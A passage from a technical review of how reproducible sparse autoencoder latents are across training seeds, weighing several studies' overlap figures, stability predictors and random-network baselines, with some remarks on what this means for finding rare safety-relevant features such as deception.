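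The same post reports that the Pythia runs shared 53% of their latents, and neither text explains the drop to 42% in the paper. A different pair of SAEs is an unlikely reason, because the model, the layer, the amount of data, the wording of the rule and the averages of 0.72 and 0.33 are all the same. The two texts may apply the rule differently. The post's plots average each latent's encoder and decoder cosines and treat every latent below 0.7 on that average as unshared. This would give a higher figure, because a latent with an encoder cosine of 0.65 and a decoder cosine of 0.80 would pass on the average but fail the stated rule. The post's result for three seeds fits this explanation, since only 35% of latents were found in just one SAE after the third run, a level the paper reaches only with nine. The explanation is a guess, but 42% is the safer number because it comes from the later,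 published version.

### Nine runs

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs and compared all 36 pairs. They counted how many latents in one SAE had no match in any of the others, and averaged over every choice of runs. With all nine SAEs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. The share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted significantly better than one that falls to zero. If that curve is right, some latents would have no counterpart no matter how many SAEs were trained, though nine runs are not much to extrapolate from.

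Latents must differ widely in how likely they are to reappear in a new run, with some returning nearly every time and others almost never. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each new run, only 0.58⁸ of them, or about 1.3%, would still be unmatched after eight other runs, but the actual figure is 35%. A latent found in only one of the nine runs isn't necessarily unique to that run, though. One with a 10% chance of reappearing each time would be missing from all eight other runs 43% of the time.

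How often a latent fires partly explains whether it has a match in other seeds. Over 10 million tokens, the most active latents tended to have a match in all eight other SAEs, and the rarest had none. The pattern was less clear in between, where many unmatched latents fired more often than the typical fully matched one. EleutherAI took this as evidence of splitting and absorption, with each seed dividing the same common concepts differently. The result for rare latents is more worrying for safety work, since latents for deception or hidden goals may well be rare.

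### Unmatched latents with accurate labels

If the latents that don't reappear with a new seed are just noise, losing them doesn't matter. To test whether they are, Paulo and Belrose generated and scored automated labels for the latents of two runs. The average detection score was 0.72, and a quarter of the labels scored above 0.8. Latents shared by more runs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of the latents found in only one SAE also had high scores.

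Their examples, with the labels shortened here, show what this looks like. The detection score follows each label.

| Cosine | Latent in the first SAE | Its partner in the second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations (0.87) | Single characters inside longer words, often not English (0.56) |
| 0.27 | Definite articles and other common words in legal text (0.91) | Punctuation or short words between clauses (0.46) |
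| 0.44 | Abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations (0.85) | Punctuation marks (0.49) |
| 0.75 | Percent signs after numbers (0.95) | Percent signs after numbers (0.97) |
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.94) | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.99) |

Paulo and Belrose chose the three unmatched pairs for their high scores in the first SAE and low scores in the second. The table therefore shows that well-described latents can be missing from another run, but not how often this happens. It also doesn't show that the second SAE lost the information. All three examples come from legal text, and the second SAE may have represented Supreme Court citations with several latents at once, which a comparison of single latents can't detect.

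Someone who trained only the second SAE and searched its labels for country names in court citations could easily have concluded that Pythia had no such feature. A label score of 0.9 is good evidence that the latent responds to what the label describes, but a researcher can't infer from it whether another seed would produce that latent.

### Which training choices change the overlap

On Pythia, two runs shared fewer latents when the dictionaries were wider or k was larger, and more when training lasted longer. The lowest overlap among the models was 30%, for the 131,000-latent SAE on Llama 3 8B. That SAE had about as many latents per dimension as the SAEs on the smaller models, so an unusually high ratio doesn't explain its low overlap, though the model and the training data also differed.

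Some of the effect of width may be an effect of training time. If the number of tokens and k stay the same, doubling the number of latents halves how often the average latent is active, and so halves how many gradient updates it gets. But the number of updates can't fully explain the differences in overlap, because a larger k gives each latent more updates and yet lowered the overlap. One plausible reason is that when more latents are active at once, there are more ways to divide the same activation among them.

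Paulo and Belrose used these trends to argue that feature absorption is not the main cause of disagreement between seeds, a change from the earlier blog post. In previous benchmarks, absorption gets worse when fewer latents are active and when training lasts longer, but disagreement between seeds shrinks under both conditions. Only width affects both in the same direction. Paulo and Belrose also found no absorption in their own SAEs, but this is weaker evidence because researchers had mostly used the test on the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to), not on MLP outputs.

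The layer made less difference. Overlap was nearly constant through the middle of the model and lower in the early layers and the last layer. SAEs on MLP outputs overlapped more than SAEs on the residual stream in GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small model, but not in Pythia.

Architecture had a clearer effect. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. Paulo and Belrose suggest that the TopK rule's discontinuity makes an already difficult loss harder to optimise, since a tiny change in activation can replace one latent in the top k with another. EleutherAI's post offers a different explanation, that ReLU SAEs optimise less aggressively for sparsity, and adds that researchers had largely abandoned them for that reason.

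None of these trends has been measured in the largest dictionaries, which have millions of latents. EleutherAI reports that the pairing algorithm took eight hours and over 300 GB of memory for 131,000 latents, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of latents.

### Why earlier work on GPT-2 found over 90% agreement

Two earlier papers reported that SAEs on GPT-2 were stable across retraining. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size and found that 94% of latents had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with some latent in the other SAE. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, also found that ordinary SAEs learned similar latents from different seeds. They show this in plots of nearest-neighbour cosines and give no percentage, although Paulo and Belrose cite both papers for overlap above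 90%.

Paulo and Belrose give two reasons for the gap, which are that the earlier SAEs were smaller and that they used ReLU. The first reason doesn't fit Braun and colleagues, whose dictionaries started with 46,080 latents, more than the 32,768 in the Pythia runs. In the SAE they studied most closely, about 26,000 latents were still alive after training, which is fewer than 32,768 but hardly few enough to explain the difference between 42% and 90%. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, but they don't break down their 94% by size in the text.

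The second reason is more convincing, partly because other differences between the experiments should have had the opposite effect. Leask and colleagues trained on 300 million tokens and Braun and colleagues on about 400 million, compared with 8 billion for Pythia, and shorter training normally lowers the overlap. Braun and colleagues' SAEs agreed even though changing the seed also changed the training text.

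A looser test may explain some of the remaining difference, since both earlier papers compared only decoder directions and let several latents share a nearest neighbour. Paulo and Belrose found that allowing shared neighbours made little difference on Pythia, but they give no separate figure for dropping the encoder requirement. The 94% therefore applies to one family of ReLU SAEs on one layer of a small model under a lenient test, and it would be a mistake to assume it holds for a TopK SAE on a large model.

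Braun and colleagues also found an exception among their own SAEs. They trained some of them *end to end*, with a loss that measured only how much the language model's output changed when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation. With this loss, different seeds produced quite different latents. The latents agreed across seeds again when the loss also included a term for matching the activations in later layers. Apparently many sets of latents can preserve a model's output equally well, so an SAE that preserves behaviour may still have latents that depend on the seed.

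### The shared seed in Gemma Scope

Few researchers train their own SAEs. Many use a public collection such as Gemma Scope and treat a latent as well established if it appears in several of the collection's SAEs. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which made Gemma Scope, told them it had initialised every SAE in the collection with the same random seed. A latent's appearance in several of these SAEs therefore doesn't show that it would appear with a different seed.

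Two SAEs can learn matching features just because they share a seed. If they have the same shape and start from the same random numbers, each latent in one SAE initially points in the same direction as its counterpart in the other. The loss has many local minima, so each latent tends to settle into a solution near its starting point. Training on similar activations can then take both copies of a latent to the same solution, even if a latent that started elsewhere would have come to represent something different. The two SAEs would then match on features that a new seed would not reproduce.

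Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) reported success in using these SAEs to match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose think this success probably depends on the shared seed. They did not measure the size of the effect, which may well vary. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a shared initialization could matter a great deal when matching their latents. For SAEs of different widths, the effect of sharing a seed depends on how the training code fills matrices of different shapes with random numbers.

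If a "deception" latent appears in Gemma Scope SAEs at three sparsity levels, that is evidence that it persists across sparsity levels when training begins from the same starting point. The three appearances are not independent discoveries, and testing the latent against a new seed would require training at least one new SAE.

### How much data reproducible latents need

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data and kept everything else in the configuration fixed. They trained SAEs on a random 1%, 5% or 10% of a stream of 500 million activations, and compared each one with a reference SAE trained on the whole stream. They measured reconstruction by how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the original activation. A score of 1 means no loss of performance, and 0 means the model predicts text as badly as if the activation were set to zero.

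Reconstruction needed very little data. A BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 80 latents active per token, had a reconstruction score of 0.979 after 5 million tokens, 0.985 after 50 million and 0.987 after the full 500 million. The latents needed much more data to become consistent across seeds. The table gives the share that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict test, and the share that passed a looser test, in which the encoder and decoder pairings only had to give the same partner.

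| Model | SAE | Strict match, 5M tokens | 25M | 50M | Same partner, 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% | 83% |
| Qwen3 8B | ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% | 82% |
| Qwen3 8B | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% | 85% |
| Pythia 160M | ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% | 80% |
| Pythia 160M | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% | 69% |

ReLU SAEs did better than BatchTopK SAEs on every model and at every budget, which supports attributing the GPT-2 results to architecture, but the ReLU SAEs were still far from 94%.

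These numbers depend heavily on the cosine threshold. For the BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3 8B with 50 million tokens, 73% of latents passed at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7. Many latents evidently have a recognisable counterpart in the reference SAE that points in a rather different direction, and that counterpart may have a different meaning. In one matched Gemma pair with an alignment between 0.4 and 0.6, the small-data SAE's label was about medical topics such as cancer, while the reference SAE's was about mathematical expressions and code.

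Automated label scores did not reveal any of this. Averaged over the BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma, the score with 50 million tokens was within 0.003 of the reference, even though fewer than a third of the latents had a strict match. An SAE can therefore appear fully trained by reconstruction and label quality, the two measures researchers check most often, when most of its latents would still change with more data.

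Three things complicate the interpretation of the match rates. First, Ghosh and colleagues report no comparison between two different SAEs both trained on 500 million tokens, so it is unclear how close 29% is to the highest achievable match rate. If two such SAEs shared only 40% of their latents, 29% would be most of what is achievable.

It is also unclear how many steps the small-data SAEs trained for. The paper says that every budget used the same number of optimisation steps, but also that each activation was used only once. With batches of 2,048, a single pass would allow about 2,400 steps at 5 million tokens and 244,000 at 500 million. If the small runs were that short, the 2% reflects a lack of training as much as a lack of data.

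Finally, the runs may have shared their starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues list the index numbers of three matched pairs from a Gemma ReLU SAE, and in two of them the latent has the same number in both SAEs (2,782 and 1,507). With at least 16,384 latents to choose from, this would be extremely unlikely if the starting weights were unrelated. Ghosh and colleagues don't state whether the seed was the same. If it was, the table shows only the effect of changing the data, and a new seed would probably give lower figures. Shared starting weights might also explain some of the high agreement on partners, since latent 2,782 was paired with the latent of the same number even though their alignment was below 0.2.

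Experiments that change the seed show the same gap between reconstruction and reproducibility. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained TopK SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. By epoch 20 (20 passes through the data), reconstruction had stopped improving, but dictionaries from different seeds were still no more similar than random ones. Their similarity then rose for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, about 2.4 times the random level. Liu saw the same delay in three Pythia models. Someone who stops training when reconstruction stops improving may therefore stop long before the latents are as reproducible as they could be.

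### How far the evidence supports a "useful decomposition"

Paulo and Belrose conclude that the latents of an SAE are a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a complete, universal list of the features a model uses. The best evidence that the list is incomplete comes from Pythia, where well-described latents from one run were missing from another. On the other models and architectures, they measured only the overlap between seeds, not how well labels described the unmatched latents. The overlap was incomplete there too, which is a reason not to treat a single run as a full inventory.

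The evidence that no universal list of features exists is weaker. Overlap was still rising with training time and data, so some of the disagreement comes from SAEs that hadn't finished learning. Chanin's synthetic SAEs also did not fully recover a list that was known to exist. The claim that SAEs "diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale" has a similar weakness, because it is based on widening the dictionary without increasing training to match. A fairer test would train the wider SAEs until their overlap stopped rising before comparing them.

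Counting latents is also different from counting features. If two runs divide the same subspace differently, all the latents involved count as unmatched, even though both runs cover the whole subspace. In their 2025 preprint, Paulo and Belrose wrote that close to 60% of learned features could depend on the seed if each latent corresponds to one feature. The published version omits this sentence.

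None of these experiments selected latents for their relevance to safety, and the published examples are about court citations, percent signs and comparative adjectives. The averages therefore don't give the odds that a particular refusal or deception latent will return under a new seed. Latents that fire often nearly always return and rare ones almost never do, so a refusal latent that fires on every harmful request might persist, while a latent for a hidden goal that the model rarely acts on might not.

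## Which features recur, and whether one run can reveal them

Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how likely individual latents are to recur across training runs by training 96 TopK SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with k = 64, and was trained on GPT-2's layer 7 residual stream activations for the same billion tokens of web text, in the same order.

### How often each latent returns

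One of the 96 SAEs serves as the anchor, and each of its latents i, with decoder direction dᵢ, gets a reappearance probability from the other 95:

Xᵢ = number of other SAEs whose best cosine with dᵢ is at least 0.7

p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / 95

A stable latent (95% or more) therefore has a match in at least 91 of the 95 SAEs, and an unstable one (5% or less) has a match in at most 4. The large number of runs matters mostly for the unstable group. If a latent has no match in 95 runs, its probability of reappearing in another run is almost certainly below about 3%. With only two runs and no match, that probability could easily be 30%.

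The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. Around 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The other 38% fall in neither group, although Gerasimov and colleagues describe the distribution as two separate groups with relatively few latents in the middle. For the overall average to be 0.75, these remaining latents must reappear in a second training run about 60% of the time on average.

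The average is higher than the 42% overlap on Pythia partly because the test ignores the encoder rows. The model, the layer's output and the dictionary size also differ. Another table in the same paper gives lower shares for what appears to be the same SAE design, 45% stable and 8% unstable. The shares could be lower because fewer SAEs were retrained. With only ten comparisons, for example, a latent must match in all ten to count as stable, and a latent with a 97% chance of matching in each would miss that mark about a quarter of the time.

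### What the two groups respond to

Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. The groups differed more in what they responded to than in how often they fired. Unstable latents typically had labels such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" or words starting with "Div", while stable latents had labels such as the phrase "no longer" and related negations, or reflexive pronouns. The table shows how often certain words occurred in labels with a detection score above 0.7.

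| Word in the label | Reappears under 5% | 5–10% | 90–95% | 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 39% | 21% | 12% | 11% |
| "starting" | 28% | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| "phrase" | 4% | 21% | 31% | 32% |

The change is steepest among the latents that recur least often. Labels for latents that recur 5% to 10% of the time mention phrases five times as often as labels for latents that recur less than 5% of the time. Labels about letters and word fragments belong mainly to latents that almost never recur.

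The two groups' labels differ enough that a language model can sort them from their wording alone. Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 100 labels, half from each group, marked only 0 or 1, and asked it to classify 100 more. It got 88% right. A label's wording is therefore an easy first hint about stability, at least for this SAE, though 100 test labels are a small sample.

To find out how much each group contributes, the researchers switched off random sets of latents and measured how much of the activation variance the SAE still explained and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token from the damaged reconstruction. They switched off four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than made up for stable latents firing about 2.4 times as often. Removing unstable latents still barely changed the explained variance and only modestly worsened the predictions, while removing a quarter as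 many stable latents did much more damage.

The result is an average over ordinary web text, so a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens can hardly affect it, however much that latent matters on the token where it fires. The experiment is good evidence that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction on ordinary text, but it doesn't show whether a particular unstable latent is important in the unusual situation that activates it.

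### Architecture, layer and training length

The share of unstable latents depends heavily on the SAE's design. All the SAEs in this table have 16,384 latents and use the same layer of GPT-2. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures.

| Architecture | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
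| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

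HierarchicalTopK trains a single dictionary to work at several values of k at once. Gerasimov and colleagues see a trade-off between stability and reconstruction in these figures. ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable latents, but they explained 83% of the variance with about 62 active latents, while TopK SAEs explained 89% with 64. Raising k in TopK SAEs improved reconstruction but steadily increased the share of unstable latents. It made no difference whether the limit on active latents applied per token or per batch.

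However, an SAE with more active latents per token can have more reproducible latents without losing much reconstruction. At an explained variance of 0.902, the JumpReLU SAE had a third as many unstable latents as the TopK SAE, but 93 active latents per token instead of 80. A ReLU SAE with 91 active latents reconstructed nearly as well as a TopK SAE with 32 and had a ninth as many unstable latents.

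The share of unstable latents also depends on the language model and the layer. In GPT-2, 22% of latents were unstable at layer 4 but only 3% at layer 10. In Gemma 2 2B, the share fell from 4% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18. This is encouraging for work on later layers of larger models, but about a third of the latents at Gemma's layer 18 still fell short of the 95% needed to count as stable.

More training reduces the share of unstable features, but only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained the main GPT-2 design on budgets from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early and then levelled off near 8%, with the last tenfold increase in data lowering it by less than two percentage points. The stable share was still growing slowly at the end, which fits the finding of Ghosh and colleagues that reproducibility keeps improving after reconstruction has stopped improving.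 The plateau comes from one layer of one small model, but it suggests that unfinished training doesn't explain all disagreement between seeds.

### Different latents in the same region

If some latents never return however long training lasts, the next possibility to check is that each run describes the same part of activation space with different latents. Gerasimov and colleagues first asked how many dimensions the unstable latents occupy. They put the decoder directions of a group into a matrix, computed its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … (which measure how much the directions extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes), and turned these into an *effective rank*:

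sₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

effective rank = exp(−Σ sₖ log sₖ)

A set of directions that extends equally along r axes and not at all along the others has an effective rank of r. In groups of equal size, the effective rank was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable latents and about 80% for stable latents.

The second step compares seeds by projecting the unstable latents of one SAE onto the r axes that best capture those of another, then measuring how much of their squared length remains. If the two groups were unrelated, about r/768 would remain. Axes from another seed captured almost as much as axes computed from the SAE's own latents. A linear classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one SAE also worked nearly as well on another. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable latents it finds with the share of latents it labels unstable that really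 are, was about 0.7, whereas calling every latent unstable would give less than 0.2.

The unstable latents therefore aren't scattered at random, but the region they share is large. An effective rank of 59% to 65% corresponds to roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, which is low only compared with the 620 or so of the stable latents. The result also describes the unstable latents as a whole, and doesn't show that a particular one, say a latent labelled "deception", belongs to a small group of directions that every run recovers. A monitor would need such a group.

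#### The synthetic model

To show that a shared subspace could produce unstable latents, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features point in general directions, and the other twenty lie in the same plane. Each activation is the sum of eight randomly chosen features, each with a strength of one. They trained TopK SAEs with different seeds on these activations.

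The eighty general features should recur more reliably than the features in the plane, because other directions can't easily substitute for them. When an activation contains two features from the plane, the SAE receives only their sum, which many other pairs of directions in the plane could also produce. As predicted, latents for the general features recurred almost every time and closely matched the true directions. Latents for the features in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time and matched poorly, although the subspaces they spanned were more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

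However, 25% is lower than we would expect from this account. As with the circle for the time of day, a handful of latents is enough to match every direction in a plane at the usual threshold of 0.7. If a second SAE also had twenty latents pointing in random directions within the plane, a given latent would have a match more than 99% of the time. So freedom to rotate within the plane can't fully explain the 25%. Either some of the learned latents point partly out of the plane, perhaps because they blend its features with general ones, or the SAE uses far fewer than twenty latents for it.

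Some evidence also suggested that the lost features remained recoverable. For activations where exactly one unstable latent was active, the researchers added that latent's direction to the part of the activation the SAE had failed to reconstruct. In the ideal case, this sum equals the missing feature. Clustering the sums and using the cluster centres as new latents brought the dictionary noticeably closer to the true features. The method requires knowing how many features lie in the plane, and retraining the encoder afterwards didn't improve reconstruction, so it is a diagnostic for the synthetic model and not yet a way to repair a real SAE.

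Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic model shows that a shared subspace can make individual latents unstable, and their GPT-2 results are consistent with that. They caution that neither proves that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way. The sizes and membership of the two groups also depend on the cosine threshold and the 5% cutoffs, though the broad pattern held under reasonable changes to both.

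### Dictionaries built from latents that return

Researchers can combine the SAEs from many training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, dropping any that had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool. They estimated how often each remaining latent reappeared, put the 16,384 most reproducible ones into a new SAE, and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

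The pooled SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. After the same brief training, an SAE built from the least reproducible latents did worse than one that started from random weights. With only a modest number of source SAEs, the selection contained few unstable latents. On SAEBench, the pooled SAE scored slightly higher than a standard one on sparse probing (0.673 against 0.656) and automated labels (0.850 against 0.818). It scored slightly lower on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, but Chanin found both benchmarks too unreliable to use, so the lower scores mean little.

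Stability and reconstruction therefore don't have to conflict, as long as it is possible to do several training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that one run with a better objective could achieve both. The brief training also undid some of the selection: in the run they show, every chosen latent began with a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3, but some then drifted towards less reproducible directions, presumably because those directions improved the reconstruction.

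Pooling has a drawback for safety work, because this selection discards latents that represent something real but appear in only one run in ten. The remaining latents are individually more trustworthy, but the dictionary may be less useful for finding something rare.

### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of SAEs is too expensive for most large models. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether measurements from a single run can predict which latents will return. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia 70M, using three seeds with the same data order and up to a billion tokens. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both other SAEs and unstable if it had a match in neither. They excluded latents that matched in only one, which removes some of the hardest cases. They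 also excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens.

Their best single predictor was *neighbour crowding*, the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE:

crowdingᵢ = (cos(dᵢ, n₁) + cos(dᵢ, n₂) + … + cos(dᵢ, n₁₀)) / 10

They combined it with five other statistics in a logistic regression and scored the result by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing gives 0.5. For example, if two stable latents have scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and two unstable ones have 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.75.

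| Statistic | AUROC alone | Loss when removed from the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Contribution to reconstruction | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Average strength when active | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Length of the encoder row | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Firing frequency | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 | 0.004 |
| All six together | 0.869 | |

Firing frequency was a weak predictor and added nothing to the other five. Contribution to reconstruction predicted well on its own but added almost nothing to the others. With all six statistics, the predictor still put about one pair in eight in the wrong order. It is useful for choosing which latents to investigate first, but it can't replace retraining when a safety claim depends on a single latent.

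Lim and colleagues found that isolated latents, rather than those in crowded regions, tended to disappear when the seed changed. They had expected the opposite, because they thought every seed would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would allow different choices.

A latent in a crowded region might seem to return just because many directions are close to it. In the first of two checks, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the entire second dictionary, which keeps its crowded and empty regions but destroys any correspondence with the first. No latent then reached a cosine of 0.7, so they labelled the closest matches as stable, in the same proportion as in the real data. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance (0.501).

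The rotation also moves the crowded regions apart, so it can't rule out accidental matches within a region that both dictionaries share. The second check compares when latents fire. A stable latent and its match fired on nearly the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of 0.03 or less. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions (0.95, against 0.87 in the most isolated). If a match were just any nearby direction, the second-best one should have correlated almost as well, so this is strong evidence that the stable latents are the same in both dictionaries. The check covered only latents that had matches, so it doesn't contradict the shared-subspace account of unstable latents.

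The predictor also worked on other dictionaries. When trained on Pythia 70M, it scored 0.846 on Pythia 160M and 0.819 on Pythia 410M, nearly as high as predictors trained on those models directly. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to suit that model. Without rescaling it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, because the reconstruction statistic varied 142 times as much in GPT-2 and outweighed the other statistics. The predictor also did poorly when trained on an early checkpoint and applied to a late one (0.697 with the original scaling).

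These findings apply only to SAEs that trained properly. At k = 256, only 3.4% of latents were stable, and 69% had stopped firing. Even among the live latents, only about 16% were stable, compared with 64% of all latents at k = 64, so dead latents explain only part of the drop. Nobody has tested the predictor on other SAE architectures.

Lim and colleagues also note that latents that fire together may still have different effects on the model. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested this for image models by removing a latent, separately removing its match from another seed, and comparing the changes in the model's output. The second change closely reproduced the first for only 12% to 70% of matched pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, and for none with random decoder directions.

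Part of the reason is that 0.7 is a loose standard for this purpose. Li shows that the relative squared difference between what two latents add to the activation is

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between their directions, ρ measures how similarly they fire, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Li accepts errors up to 0.25. At c = 0.7 the error can't go below 0.51, even if the latents fire on identical tokens and have the most favourable strengths. Later layers can shrink or enlarge the difference, but a match at 0.7 begins with a large one. A stable latent is therefore one that other runs find again approximately, and someone who wants to carry a steering result from one SAE to another needs a much closer match.

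### Good labels from random networks

Stability would matter less if a good label were enough to show that a latent represents something the model had learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random weights. Some versions randomized all the weights, while others kept the original token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input). As a negative control, they fed a trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that a word such as "small" had a different vector each time it appeared.

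A language model then labelled 100 latents from each SAE, and another test measured how well each label identified the tokens that activated its latent. Labels for the negative control scored close to chance. Labels for the random networks scored much higher, often about as high as those for the trained model. The gap between the random networks and the trained model was narrow for the largest models and wider for the smallest.

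Random networks can produce good labels because they preserve much of the structure of their input. If an activation x is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

which is the same sparse combination with different directions. An SAE can find those directions although the network has learned nothing. One latent from a random network fired on the word "small", and another on "papers". The labels for such latents can be perfectly accurate, because the latents do detect those words.

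The trained and random networks did differ in how varied the tokens that activated their latents were. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero for a latent that always fires on the same token and rises as its activity spreads over more tokens. In random networks, latents that responded to many different tokens usually had poor labels. Only the trained model also had latents that fired on many different tokens and still fitted one description. An average label score doesn't show this difference. Heap and colleagues treat entropy as a rough measure of abstractness, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

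Cross-seed stability distinguishes the trained model from a random one much more clearly. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable group collapsed and unstable latents dominated over a wide range of cosine thresholds, even though many labels still scored well. They therefore recommend stability as a null check. One plausible reason for the collapse is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and the SAE only 16,384 latents, so only some tokens can get their own latent, and in a random network there is little to make those the same tokens in every run.

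#### Trained SAEs against partly random ones

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the language model intact and randomizes part of the SAE instead. One baseline freezes the decoder directions at random values, another freezes the encoder rows at random values, and a third trains the decoder but keeps each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. This table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B at layer 12, with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active per token. Each baseline uses the better of two kinds of random starting weights.

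| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country a city is in, without altering others. On automated labels, the SAE whose decoder stayed near its random initialization scored 0.88, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90.

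The paper's summary that random baselines "match" trained SAEs overstates how well the baselines do. It compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline does best on each measure, and no single baseline performs comparably on all of them. Across the models and layers in the study, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The more important finding is that the gaps in probing and editing were often small, so an SAE can do fairly well on these tests with half of its parts left random.

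The strongest baseline is also less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to another direction perpendicular to that starting point. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, that leaves plenty of room to learn. *Sanity Checks* doesn't compare this baseline across seeds, but doing so would probably expose a problem that label scores don't reveal. If latents in two such SAEs both moved as far as allowed towards the same feature, their cosine would be only about 0.36, because their random starting points would be nearly perpendicular.

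#### What a good label is worth

The latents for "small" in random networks have accurate labels, so a high label score doesn't show that the model learned anything in training. Requiring a minimum label score also does little to select stable latents. In the GPT-2 experiment, the ratio of stable to unstable latents was about 5.3 in the whole dictionary and about 6.4 among latents with a label score above 0.7. That threshold was easy to pass because the test used only 14 excerpts, 2 of them random. If the other 12 all activated the latent, a scorer that always answered "yes" would get 0.86.

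Perfect scores were more informative because they were about 4.5 times as common among stable latents, which would raise the ratio to roughly 24 to 1. The label's content also helps, as GPT-5's 88% accuracy shows. A label about a grammatical construction or a broad meaning justifies some confidence, but one about an unusual string of letters is suspect even when it scores well.

### Latents that are rare but abstract

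Many safety-relevant latents would be abstract, since deception, for example, can take almost any wording. Abstract latents tend to be stable, but safety-relevant latents may also be rare, and rare latents tend to be unstable.

Abstractness seems to be the stronger influence in the GPT-2 data. Among latents whose well-scored labels contain the word "phrase", stable ones outnumbered unstable ones by about 50 to 1, compared with less than 2 to 1 for labels containing "substring". But "phrase" is a crude stand-in for abstractness, because many of these labels describe a fixed expression such as "no longer", which is much easier to define than an intention to mislead.

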